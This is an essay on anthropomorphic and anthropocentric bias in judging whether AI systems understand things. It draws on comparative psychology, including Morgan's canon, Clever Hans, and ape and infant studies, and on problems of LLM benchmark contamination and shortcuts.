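# Anthropomorphic and anthropocentric bias in judging what AI systems understand

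## Two errors in judging what a machine understands

People can make two errors when judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system understands something. They can attribute human abilities to it on weak evidence, or they can deny it abilities because it does not perform or work as a person does. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call the tendencies behind these errors anthropomorphic bias and anthropocentric bias. Researchers who study animal minds have argued over both since the 1890s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have brought the argument into computer science.

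A single puzzle can invite both errors. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI models on grid puzzles. The solver sees a few before-and-after examples, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the answer is a single cell. A human participant described the rule as selecting the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, received the puzzle as text, with a number standing for each colour. It gave the right answer and a strange rule: find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one.

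The rule fits the examples in the puzzle by accident. In an invented line coded 2, 5, 8, each value occurs once, and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the line is reordered as 5, 2, 8, the middle cell is 2, but the rule still returns 5.

An observer who looks only at the answer may conclude that the model understands "middle". Another who reads the rule may conclude that the model must be shuffling numbers, because nothing that understood the puzzle would come up with such a rule. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence. The first observer never tried a line where going by position and going by number give different answers. The second could rightly object that the rule would fail on such a line, but that is different from objecting that the rule is odd, and one bad rule does not settle what the model can do elsewhere. Beger and colleagues found that a model's individual answers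 varied from run to run. They also caution that a stated rule may not reflect how the model solved the puzzle, although rule and answer agreed in most of the cases they checked.

### The two biases, and how one breeds the other

Anthropomorphic bias is crediting a nonhuman system with human abilities without sufficient evidence. Anthropocentric bias is holding a nonhuman system to human standards without justification, and so missing or dismissing abilities it has. These definitions follow *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026), which counts reasoning as biased when it lacks adequate justification, so a biased judge can be right by luck and a careful judge can be wrong. Comparing a machine with a person is biased only when nobody can justify letting the comparison decide whether the machine has an ability.

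Anthropomorphic bias has the longer record in computing. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, recalls ELIZA, a 1960s program that only filled in sentence templates but left some users feeling that it sympathised with their problems. Anthropocentric bias is harder to notice, because human judges rarely see the human way of doing things as a special standard.

Correcting for one bias can introduce the other. Suppose a judge who has been fooled by fluent chatbots decides to credit a model with understanding a concept only if it also explains its answers as a person would. The judge will wrongly credit fewer models, but will also overlook more models that have the ability and express it badly. A judge who instead excuses every failure as a problem of wording or format will overlook fewer real abilities but credit more imaginary ones. Making the standard stricter or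 looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

Something similar happened in the study of animal minds. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, that field put great effort into avoiding false positives and has only recently faced the danger of false negatives. The effort to avoid false positives included Morgan's canon, an 1894 rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one suffices, and the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums. On the same account, critics of AI have examined the machine's performance closely but have paid little attention to how the humans it is compared with are chosen and scored. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner finds a comparative bias in four familiar complaints about deep neural networks, the family of programs that includes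 language models: that they need too much data, that they are brittle, that nobody can see how they work, and that they chase rewards instead of learning real solutions. Millière and Rathkopf suspect, plausibly, that the anthropocentric habit grows out of a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence to describe cases in which a system's behaviour and ability differ. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. Performance is what a system observably does, and competence, as textbooks often define it, is the internal knowledge behind that behaviour. This definition is a problem when applied to machines, because some people hold that only humans can know things in the relevant sense, and they will say that the distinction begs the question.

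Millière and Rathkopf therefore redefine both terms. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. In the preprint, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) wrote "ideal conditions". In the published version, they explain that conditions could be ideal for a system merely through luck, as when the right answers on a test happen to be very common words. "Ideal" has to mean that the ability can operate without obstruction. An auxiliary factor is an influence from outside the ability that lowers performance, such as an unfamiliar answer format.

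The new wording resolves the dispute about knowledge, but people can still disagree about what an ability includes, and they must settle that before they can say which influences lie outside it. For example, when a model can't put a rule into words, that counts as a failure of understanding if stating the rule is part of understanding it. Otherwise, the demand for words is an auxiliary factor, and the failure proves little about whether the model understands the rule.

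Two students, one a cheat and one paralysed by nerves, supply the cases in which performance misleads. With two ordinary students added, the possibilities are these:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the competence** | A student who has learnt the material answers correctly | A student who has learnt the material panics and answers badly |
| **Lacks the competence** | A student who has learnt nothing copies the answers | A student who has learnt nothing has nothing to write |

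A machine can fall into any of the four cells without dishonesty or nerves. If Claude Sonnet 4 reached its answer by sorting colour codes, its success, like a copied answer, did not come from understanding the concept "middle". The same experiments also produced a counterpart to the panicking student, because the main scoring counted a correct grid as wrong when a model wrote it in the wrong format, such as with slashes between the rows.

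Psychologists who test people doubt some successes and excuse some failures. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers tend to doubt language models' successes but take their failures at face value. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same complaint in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, writing that the distinction "cuts both ways". But they warn that anyone who blames a failure on something other than missing competence needs independent evidence for that explanation, because otherwise any theory could be defended this way. The panicking student can provide such evidence by passing a comparable test in a quiet room.

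### A working sense of "understanding"

"Understanding" can mean many things, and one modest sense of it can be tested. In this sense, understanding a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, draw inferences from it, explain it, and notice when something violates it. For example, someone who understands "middle" can find the middle cell in a vertical line of seven after seeing only horizontal lines, infer that three cells lie on each side of it, explain what makes it the middle, and notice that a line of two has no middle cell.

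People who can explain something well can usually make good predictions about it too, so a teacher who hears a good explanation expects both and is usually right. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this expectation does not carry over to language models, in which many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. A model may explain something well but fail to predict it or to spot an error about it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) includes a similar qualification about the usual signs of understanding, such as explaining, predicting, handling counterfactuals and solving hard new cases. These signs indicate understanding because it is difficult to show all of them consistently without a mental model of the subject, "at least for human agents".

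In both works, understanding is more than a list of abilities. It lies inside the system, in a compressed mental model or in sound internal mechanisms that control the output. The list leaves open whether understanding requires anything beyond the abilities, but it is useful in practice because people who disagree about what must go on inside a system can still agree on whether a model found the middle of the line.

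Some would rather drop the word "understand". Queloz and Beckmann distinguish "anthropomorphisers", who apply it freely to language models, from "deflationists", who want only statistical or mathematical descriptions, and "indifferentists", who do not care how a model works so long as its outputs are good. They answer the last two with the example of a doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether to trust it. Describing the model as matrix multiplication does not help her, because the description applies equally to a brilliant diagnosis and a ludicrous one. A score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark (a standard set of test questions) helps little more, since she consulted the model precisely because the patient was unusual. She needs to find out whether the model has tracked how the causes, symptoms and treatments of the disease are connected or has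 matched surface patterns, and that is most of what people mean by asking whether it understands. The argument establishes that this distinction is indispensable. It gives less reason to keep the word itself, but that matters little for testing.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. The abilities listed above concern only functional understanding, so consciousness is a separate question.

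### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be whole words or fragments of rarer ones. In a textbook example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, one common method cuts the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens, with "Lei" and "den" as separate pieces and the full stop as a token of its own. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

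P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The surrounding software uses these probabilities to pick one token, often partly at random, then adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities come from training, in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Further training then shapes the model towards useful answers.

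The prompt is the text that a user supplies. It may contain worked examples, as the grid puzzles do, and a few examples can improve performance considerably without changing the model's internal numbers. The model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to doing arithmetic with pen and paper instead of mentally. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. Reasoning models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, have had extra training in working this way, and a tester can often set how much of it they may do.

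These mechanics make the rule about the second smallest value less strange. The model received digits, which have a natural order, unlike the colours in the pictures shown to the human participants. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether people shown rows of digits would pick up some of the same patterns.

Describing a model's basic mechanism, as in "it only predicts the next token", does not settle whether the model understands anything. That description is true both of a model that has memorised the answer to a sum and of one that has learnt to add. Millière and Buckner call judging a model's abilities from such a description the "Re-description Fallacy", because the description restates what the model does without explaining how.

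### Contamination, shortcuts and construct validity

A model may pass a test because it has in effect already seen the answers. This can happen through contamination, when test items, perhaps with their solutions, get into the training data. Contamination is hard to prevent because language models learn from so much of the internet, and a search for exact matches will miss a paraphrase. Mitchell reports a sign of contamination from 2023. On one set of coding problems, GPT-4 did much better on those published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. The grid puzzle about the middle cell comes from ConceptARC, a collection that has been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) say that contamination cannot be ruled out for recent models, and they generated 1,600 new puzzles partly for this reason.

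A shortcut is a regularity that lets a model answer test items correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Writing new items doesn't rule out a shortcut if they happen to share the regularity. Mitchell describes an image classifier that identified malignant skin tumours partly by the presence of a ruler, which photographs of harmless growths usually lacked. Another system matched human scores on a reasoning test in which answers containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct. The second smallest colour code is the same kind of shortcut.

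Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It depends on the kind of subject taking the test, so an exam that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Examiners assume that a candidate has not memorised a library of past exams, and that someone who answers one question correctly could answer a very similar one. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that AI systems can break such assumptions through memorisation, approximate retrieval and shortcuts.

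The assumption about similar questions can be checked directly. In 2023 Mitchell took an exam question on which a professor had given ChatGPT an A+, wrote a different question on the same concept, and got an incoherent reply. That check used only one question and an old model. Mondorf and colleagues have since run a far larger check, in which each new puzzle had ten test grids governed by the same rule. The best of the openly available models they evaluated solved about 63 per cent of the grids, but no model solved all ten grids for even 24 per cent of the puzzles. A single right answer from these models was therefore weak evidence that they could apply the rule reliably. A wrong answer did not necessarily mean that a model lacked the rule, since a mistake in copying out a large grid also counted as a failure.

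### Four views of the proper standard

Researchers who accept these distinctions still disagree about which standard to use. Some, in the tradition of Morgan's canon, think a judge should rule out simpler explanations of a model's behaviour before crediting it with understanding. Others think human standards lead judges to miss real competence, either because they ignore auxiliary factors (auxiliary oversight) or because they reject any method that differs from the human one (mechanistic chauvinism). Evidentialists hold that no explanation, simple or generous, should take priority before the evidence is weighed. Still others would keep human understanding as the standard, arguing that people are the only undisputed example of a mind that thinks with language and that the models learnt from what people wrote.

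## The case for ruling out simpler explanations first

The argument in the tradition of Morgan's canon is that people easily see minds like their own, and a humanlike explanation will nearly always fit the behaviour that suggested it. If a dog opens a gate, the explanation that it knows what latches do fits, but several simpler explanations may fit too. Proponents therefore want to withhold credit for understanding until someone has tested the simpler explanations and found that they fail.

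In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all smiling. All three look happy at first, but in monkeys the expression is a sign of terror, and the robot smiles because a program has classified somebody's face. The tendency to see human feelings in a chatbot is called the Eliza effect, after the chatbot ELIZA. Mitchell warns that this habit misleads scientists too.

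### Romanes, Morgan and the dog at the gate

George Romanes, a friend of Charles Darwin, published *Animal Intelligence* in 1882. He had few experiments to draw on, so he collected anecdotes, and he felt obliged to quote his witnesses' interpretations along with their observations. Several witnesses had seen ants bury dead ants. One described a funeral procession, and another thought the ants had killed idlers and then buried them. Romanes attributed the habit to sanitation, which natural selection would favour. Thomas (2019) points out in *Morgan's Canon* that Romanes wanted only the fact of the burials from his witnesses, but the psychologist Margaret Washburn still ridiculed the funerals in print.

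Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, wanted a rule for interpreting animal behaviour, because a witness can accurately report what the ants did and still be wrong about why. Thomas rejects the common textbook account of Morgan's canon as an attack on Romanes and his anecdotes. Morgan objected to a way of interpreting behaviour, whoever used it. He called Romanes's collection of anecdotes "most valuable", and in an 1895 eulogy he praised the care with which Romanes had discussed it.

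In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan set out the rule that we may "in no case" interpret an action as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". He counted reasoning with concepts among the higher faculties and learning from experience among the lower ones.

Morgan's best-known example was his fox terrier, Tony, who learnt by accident to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head and waiting for the gate to swing open. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) quotes a passage in which Morgan spells out the reasoning an onlooker might ascribe to the dog: the latch is holding the gate shut, so lifting it will free the gate. But Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate, pushing his head between the bars to look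 at the road. After three or four minutes he happened to put it under the latch. He had already pulled back and begun looking out elsewhere when he noticed the gate swinging open, and he bolted. He then needed nearly three weeks, and about a dozen outings, before he went straight to the right gap, though he should have learnt faster if he had understood what the latch did.

The finished trick looks the same under either explanation. Morgan could tell which was right because he knew how Tony had learnt it. With another of Tony's tricks, he changed the task. He threw a ball into a corner so that it bounced off the left-hand wall, and within four days the dog had learnt to cut across and meet it. On the fifth day Morgan bounced the ball off the right-hand wall. Tony ran to the left as before and took eleven minutes to find the ball. Anyone who had seen only the first four days might have thought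 he had some understanding of angles.

Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in cages, which Morgan also reports, are a clearer example. Some cages opened when the cat pulled a loop of cord, and others when it licked or scratched itself. The cats learnt to escape from both kinds, and over time the lick shrank to a trace of one. Licking or scratching has no mechanical connection to a door opening that a cat could understand, so learning from success is enough to explain how the cats escaped from those cages.

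An explanation in terms of a lower process still has to account for the behaviour. Another writer of the period described a dog that chased a rabbit nearly every morning along a curved shrubbery and always lost it down a drain at the end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit there. The writer supposed that the dog had worked out that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought that the sight of the rabbit had simply reminded the dog of the drain. L. T. Hobhouse, who had run his own animal experiments, objected that this was not enough, because the dog wanted the rabbit and had to expect it to reach the drain shortly. Morgan replied that he had always counted such expectations as part of learning from experience. He could therefore explain the dog's behaviour without geometry, but only with a fuller account of what the "lower" process could do.

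### What the canon has to do with simplicity

Morgan denied that his canon makes the simplest explanation the best one, though people often read it that way. He admitted that "the dog worked it out" is often the simpler story, and warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Creation by decree, he noted, is a simpler account of living things than evolution, and a sudden crack in the earth is a simpler origin for the Colorado canyon than ages of erosion by a river. The short explanation of the dog's behaviour also assumes that the dog has a complex mind. Even so, Thomas found that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005 presented the canon as a rule of simplicity, and only three described it accurately overall.

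According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the canon is still mostly read as a preference for simplicity. The same entry describes a more defensible use, which depends on what biologists know about a species. Nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, including honeybees, show associative learning, in which an animal comes to link events or actions with what follows them. If researchers already know that an animal learns this way, they have good reason to check whether this simpler process accounts for a new feat before proposing that the animal also understands causes.

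In a later edition, Morgan added that an observer may interpret an action in terms of a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has that process. This makes his canon less severe than its reputation. He was less persuasive in answering the complaint that the canon is ungenerous to animals. He was right that generosity assumes the animal has the faculty in question. But he also thought that underrating an animal could hardly have the practical consequences of misjudging a neighbour, and few people who work on animal welfare would now agree.

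### Morgan's argument from evolution

People's tendency to over-attribute higher mental faculties does not by itself show that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who attributes them. Morgan looked to evolution for a further reason to put it there.

People know only their own minds directly, so they must interpret other minds by analogy with their own. Morgan compared them to a spring-driven chronometer that tries to explain a weight-driven clock and wrongly infers a mainspring. He then described three ways to picture a dog's mind. It might be a human mind without the highest faculties, a human mind with every faculty reduced in proportion, or a mind with some faculties stronger than a human's and others weaker or absent. Morgan expected the third, uneven pattern because evolution fits each species to its own way of life. That pattern is also the hardest for people to apply, because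 they can't infer it from the proportions of their own minds. An animal may well have stopped at a stage where a higher faculty has not yet evolved from a lower one.

Philosophers have generally thought this argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, and they trace it to two assumptions of Morgan's:

1. An organism that has a higher mental faculty must also have the lower one.
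2. A new mental faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage.

Tony's gate shows how these lead to the canon. Suppose a dog can learn to open it from experience alone. A dog that could also reason about means and ends would still be able to learn from experience, because any animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one. The choice is therefore between a dog that only learns and a dog that learns and reasons, and either could open the gate. Reasoning would have evolved in dogs only if it let them do something useful that they could not already do by learning. Since they could already open this gate by learning, the trick is no evidence that dogs evolved reasoning. Anyone who wants to credit Tony with reasoning must find behaviour that learning alone would not produce.

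The assumption that reasoners are also learners could not carry the argument alone. It does guarantee that

P(Tony can learn) ≥ P(Tony can reason),

because every case in which he reasons is also a case in which he learns. But the rival to "Tony can reason" is "Tony can learn and cannot reason", and the inequality does not rank those two. Only the assumption about advantage bears on that choice, since it ties the existence of reasoning to some benefit beyond what learning already gives.

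Even if we grant both assumptions, the argument shows only that Tony's trick does not support the claim that he reasons, not that he doesn't reason. Dogs might have evolved reasoning for some other purpose and then used it to open gates, and Morgan's rider about independent evidence allows for this. Clatterbuck and Sober say their main aim is to locate the argument within Morgan's wider framework, and they do not defend the canon. Both assumptions concern animals shaped by natural selection, so the argument does not apply to language models as it stands.

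### Clever Hans

The most famous case for caution is Hans, a horse that a former mathematics teacher named von Osten exhibited daily in a Berlin courtyard in 1904, free of charge. Hans answered questions mainly by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, named the day of the week on which a date would fall, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud seemed unlikely because Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. A well-known zoologist declared in a newspaper that the horse could count.

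In Mitchell's retelling, an official German board declared Hans's abilities genuine in 1904, and the solution came in 1907. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who took part, gives a different account in his introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911). The commission of September 1904 asked only whether anyone was using tricks. It found none, said it had also ruled out unintentional signals of the familiar kinds, and recommended further research. Much of the public took this to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf was willing to believe that too, but only if a careful examination ruled out every other explanation. He published the solution in December 1904.

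Until then, the sceptics had done no better than the believers. Various people were sure that the secret was von Osten's slouch hat, his hand as it went to the pocket of carrots, the horse's sense of smell, or an exceptional memory. These explanations were all less flattering to Hans than arithmetic, but they were wrong, which shows why unflattering explanations need testing as much as flattering ones do.

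Oskar Pfungst, Stumpf's colleague, ran the tests. His main control was to ask questions that nobody present knew the answer to. To test reading, he showed Hans a card with a number on it that no person could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ordinary ones to rule out fatigue or bad temper as the cause of the failures. As a second control, he fitted Hans with large blinders so that the horse could hear the questioner but not see him.

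| What Hans had to do | Questioner knew the answer and was visible | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% correct (42 trials) | 8% correct when nobody knew the number (49 trials) |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 correct | 3 of 31 correct when nobody knew the sum |
| Find a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 correct | 0 of 12 correct when the questioner did not know its place |
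| Tap a requested number while wearing large blinders | 89% correct when he could see the questioner (56 trials) | 6% correct when he could not (35 trials) |

The believers already had an explanation for Hans's failures with questioners who did not know the answer. They said he could sense the questioner's ignorance, lost respect for him, and played about. The blinders ruled out this explanation, because Hans failed even when the questioner knew the answer. But the blinders had to be large enough to block his view. Von Osten had first supplied a small pair, and in 39 of the 108 trials with those, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72 per cent of these doubtful trials right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that he did not need to see the questioner, and several observers had made this mistake.

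Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and body very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Questioners made both movements unintentionally. To check that the man moved before the horse did, one observer timed the man and another timed the horse with stopwatches. The gap averaged 0.45 seconds over 127 measurements, although the order was harder to establish with von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst could make Hans fail by holding his own head still, or make him tap any number by moving it deliberately, even without asking a question.

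Hans had a remarkable ability to detect head movements that a circus manager and thousands of spectators had missed, and Stumpf admitted that he had not thought a horse's eyesight capable of it. Because Pfungst was sceptical, he not only disproved Hans's supposed arithmetic but also discovered this ability, which people who believed in the arithmetic would have had no reason to look for. Von Osten was astonished and furious with the horse when the first trials with blinders failed, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as ever, and he later forbade further experiments. Karl Krall, a wealthy jeweller who had never accepted Pfungst's explanation, inherited Hans in 1909 (Center for Inquiry, 2013).

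### The helper and the hinderer

Experimental controls settled the question of Hans's abilities within a few months. In Mitchell's other historical example, from research on babies, the first experimenters were already careful, and the question has taken much longer to settle.

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007) reported that babies as young as six months prefer those who help others. The babies watched wooden shapes with stuck-on eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it up to the top, and in another a square pushed it down to the bottom. The experimenters then encouraged each baby to reach for the triangle or the square, and nearly all chose the helper. To test simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, the experimenters also ran controls, in which the babies showed no clear preference.

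In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf noticed that those controls had not covered the circle's bouncing. The circle bounced briefly after reaching the top but never bounced in the scene with the hinderer, so the babies may simply have liked bouncing. Scarf's group rebuilt the scene in three versions, with the bounce after the help, after the hindrance, or after both. The babies preferred the character from the scene with the bounce, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both scenes.

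J. K. Hamlin, the first author of the 2007 paper, replied in 2015 with new experiments indicating that small differences in how Scarf's group had staged the scenes might have kept the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. If so, the babies had no help or hindrance to judge, and their choices were little evidence of how they judge it. In 2024 a third group published a replication with many more babies in 37 laboratories and found no significant difference between how often babies chose the helper and the hinderer.

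Mitchell rightly calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. It does not establish that bouncing explains the 2007 results, and since reaching measures only preference, babies might still tell a helper from a hinderer without preferring either. Still, the hypothesis had looked well supported after its first set of controls, and only rivals who wanted to disprove it found the weakness.

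### Bringing the habit to AI

Mitchell told these stories in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, because she thinks AI researchers seldom work this way. They usually report how many benchmark items a model got right without testing other explanations for its success. One possible explanation is what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A model may piece together the answer to a question it has never seen from similar questions and answers in its training data.

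Approximate retrieval is the simpler explanation here, much as learning from experience was in Morgan's argument. It fits many successes, and the way to detect it is to change the task, as Morgan did with the ball, so that the familiar response fails but a system with the ability would still succeed. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles set in invented alphabets. People solved these about as well as the originals, but the GPT models of the time did worse on them.

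Her lecture gave six principles for evaluating babies, animals and machines:

1. **Be aware of your own anthropomorphic bias.** It can lead people to assume, for example, that a pet dog understands their emotions.
2. **Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for the alternatives.** Mitchell considers this perhaps the most important of the six, and the one that AI researchers largely ignore.
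3. **Vary the test items.** An ability that disappears when irrelevant details change is narrower than it looked.
4. **Be curious about how the system does it.** Many young children can count aloud before they know what the numbers mean as quantities, so the recital alone reveals little.
5. **Distinguish performance from competence.** Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, because they do not search for a toy under a cloth. Many later psychologists think that they do know, but forget the toy or cannot coordinate the search.
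6. **Analyse failures and publish negative results.** GPT-4, for example, made more mistakes when the correct answer was an improbable string of words than on an equivalent task with a more probable answer, which is a clue to how it worked.

Publishing incentives discourage researchers from following the last principle. Mitchell quotes a comparative psychologist's complaint that journals dislike "killjoy explanations", and says that AI researchers who offer them are told their results are not worth publishing because the models are improving so fast. Newer models may pass tests that GPT-4 failed, but a better score on the same items would not show how they did it.

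A rule of caution needs the principle about competence to protect against the opposite mistake, failing to credit a real ability. *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* (2022) observes that Morgan's approach has its own bias towards such false negatives. Defenders of the approach can answer that withholding credit is not the same as denying the ability, and that a later experiment can still reveal it, but this answer is good only if someone runs the experiment.

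## The case that human standards hide nonhuman competence

To pass any test of an ability, a subject must also notice the right things, want the reward and respond in the expected way. Test designers easily overlook these extra demands because most humans meet them without effort. Critics of human standards argue that many animals had the ability being tested but failed because of the extra demands, and that AI models can fail in the same way. Later tests will not correct the mistaken conclusion that the ability is absent if they all repeat the same demand.

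### Animals that failed the first test

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of dogs and object permanence, the ability to keep track of an object that is out of sight. In the invisible displacement test, an experimenter hides a treat in a container, carries it to a place the dog cannot see, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that has kept track of the treat should search the new place. Dogs did not do so reliably, so early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence.

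Later researchers suspected that the container had caused the dogs' failure. An experiment published in 2014 found that moving the reward in a container made dogs do worse even when the displacement was visible, apparently because they followed the container instead of the treat. This explained the failure but did not show that dogs have object permanence. The evidence for that came from other tasks, which used several independent measures.

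The objects used in a test may also have hidden what chimpanzees can do. In the object-choice task, an experimenter hides food under one of several objects and gives a hint, for example by looking at the right one. Great apes often fail this task, though they readily follow another's gaze in other situations. Byrnit suggests that the cups and screens may distract them from the hint. In a 1998 experiment she cites, chimpanzees that had done badly on the standard task used the experimenter's gaze to find food hidden in a tube.

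Sometimes the obstacle was the social situation. Tomasello (2018), looking back on his own research comparing apes with children, recalls that early studies of what apes understand about other minds gave mostly negative results, and that nearly all of them required the ape to cooperate with a human. A person would point to a hiding place, and the apes failed whether or not that person knew where the food was. Experimenters got different results when they made the situation competitive. As Buckner reports in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), both sides of the debate agree that chimpanzees have had some success in responding to what a competitor can see but have largely failed in cooperative tasks. They disagree about whether success in competition is enough to count as understanding another mind.

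### Apes and children

These cases concern single tests. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in West Africa, made a broader complaint about experiments that compare apes with human children. Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), listed five ways in which experimenters routinely treated the two differently:

1. The children lived freely in families, and the apes lived in captivity.
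2. The children dealt with an experimenter of their own species, and the apes usually did not.
3. The children sat in the same room as the experimenter, while a physical barrier separated the apes from theirs.
4. Young children had a parent close by, and young apes did not have their mothers.
5. The tasks and materials were human ones.

Boesch then reviewed 23 studies, published over ten years, that had directly compared humans with apes. All of them used captive apes. He counted how many had concluded that humans were superior, and whether they had used barriers or let a parent stay with the child. He gives the totals and the two extreme cases, and the mixed cases follow by subtraction:

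| Studies concluding that humans were superior | Parent with the child | No parent present |
|---|---|---|
| **Barrier for the apes** | 10 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| **No barrier** | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |

The pattern doesn't show which difference mattered, or whether either did. Barriers and parents usually occurred together, and only two studies had a parent without a barrier. Researchers may also have used this arrangement most often for social tasks at which children really are better. The conclusion had no statistically significant association with whether the apes faced a human experimenter, though that might seem the most obvious handicap.

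Boesch had specific reasons to suspect that the barriers and the parents affected the results. When an experimenter points, a child sees a finger aimed directly at an object, but an ape behind a partition sees it aimed through another object, and often from a different distance. A child on a parent's lap may pick up unintended hints, as Clever Hans did from his questioners. Boesch also noticed that experimenters who compared apes with dogs had tested the dogs without a barrier. He also objected that a chimpanzee's failure with a human partner shows, at most, that it does not attribute a mind to humans, and that it might still attribute one to other chimpanzees.

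In reply, Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, argued that experimental controls already dealt with most of these threats, including the species of the experimenter. A control might give the apes a second task that keeps the same human and barrier but doesn't require the ability being studied. If they pass it, neither the human nor the barrier can easily explain why they fail the main task. This is a good answer when the two tasks match, but a barrier could still interfere with understanding a pointing gesture without affecting a task that involves no pointing.

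Tomasello and Call also wrote that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, suggested they have more. This counts against the idea that captivity always reduces apes' cognitive skills, but it supports Boesch's more general claim that upbringing affects test results. Boesch himself had cited Kanzi, a young bonobo who spontaneously learnt to use symbols while trainers spent years trying and failing to teach them to his mother.

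Leavens, Bard and Hopkins returned to the question of upbringing in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017). They started from Stephen Jay Gould's criticism that human intelligence testing had compared groups with unequal preparation, often in unsuitable conditions. According to the University of Portsmouth's summary of their paper, *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition*, it is no surprise that apes raised in institutions do worse than children from Western families on Western customs such as pointing. Tomasello conceded in 2018 that the settings and methods for apes and children "of course" had not been identical, but he had thought the comparison worth pursuing anyway. It is still uncertain how much of the difference would remain between apes and children with comparable upbringings.

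### What makes a test species-fair

A species-fair test makes comparable, though not necessarily identical, incidental demands on each kind of subject. In 1939 two researchers tested humans and chimpanzees in the same cages, but being in a cage was not the same experience for both species.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the point with studies of how different creatures learn from rewards. Psychologists may give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. Giving all three money would make the procedure uniform but ruin the comparison, because rodents have no use for money.

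The responses a test relies on need the same care. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed babies puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. This test needs no skill with the hands, but interpreting the results means assuming that a longer look indicates surprise, so the test needs its own controls.

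To design a fair test, an experimenter has to decide what the ability includes, list what else the task requires, and check that each kind of subject can meet those other requirements. Given the ape–child dispute, the list should also include the subjects' past experience. A chimpanzee that has never seen anyone point at food for its benefit lacks experience that most children have by the time they reach the laboratory.

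### Anthropodenial and anthropofabulation

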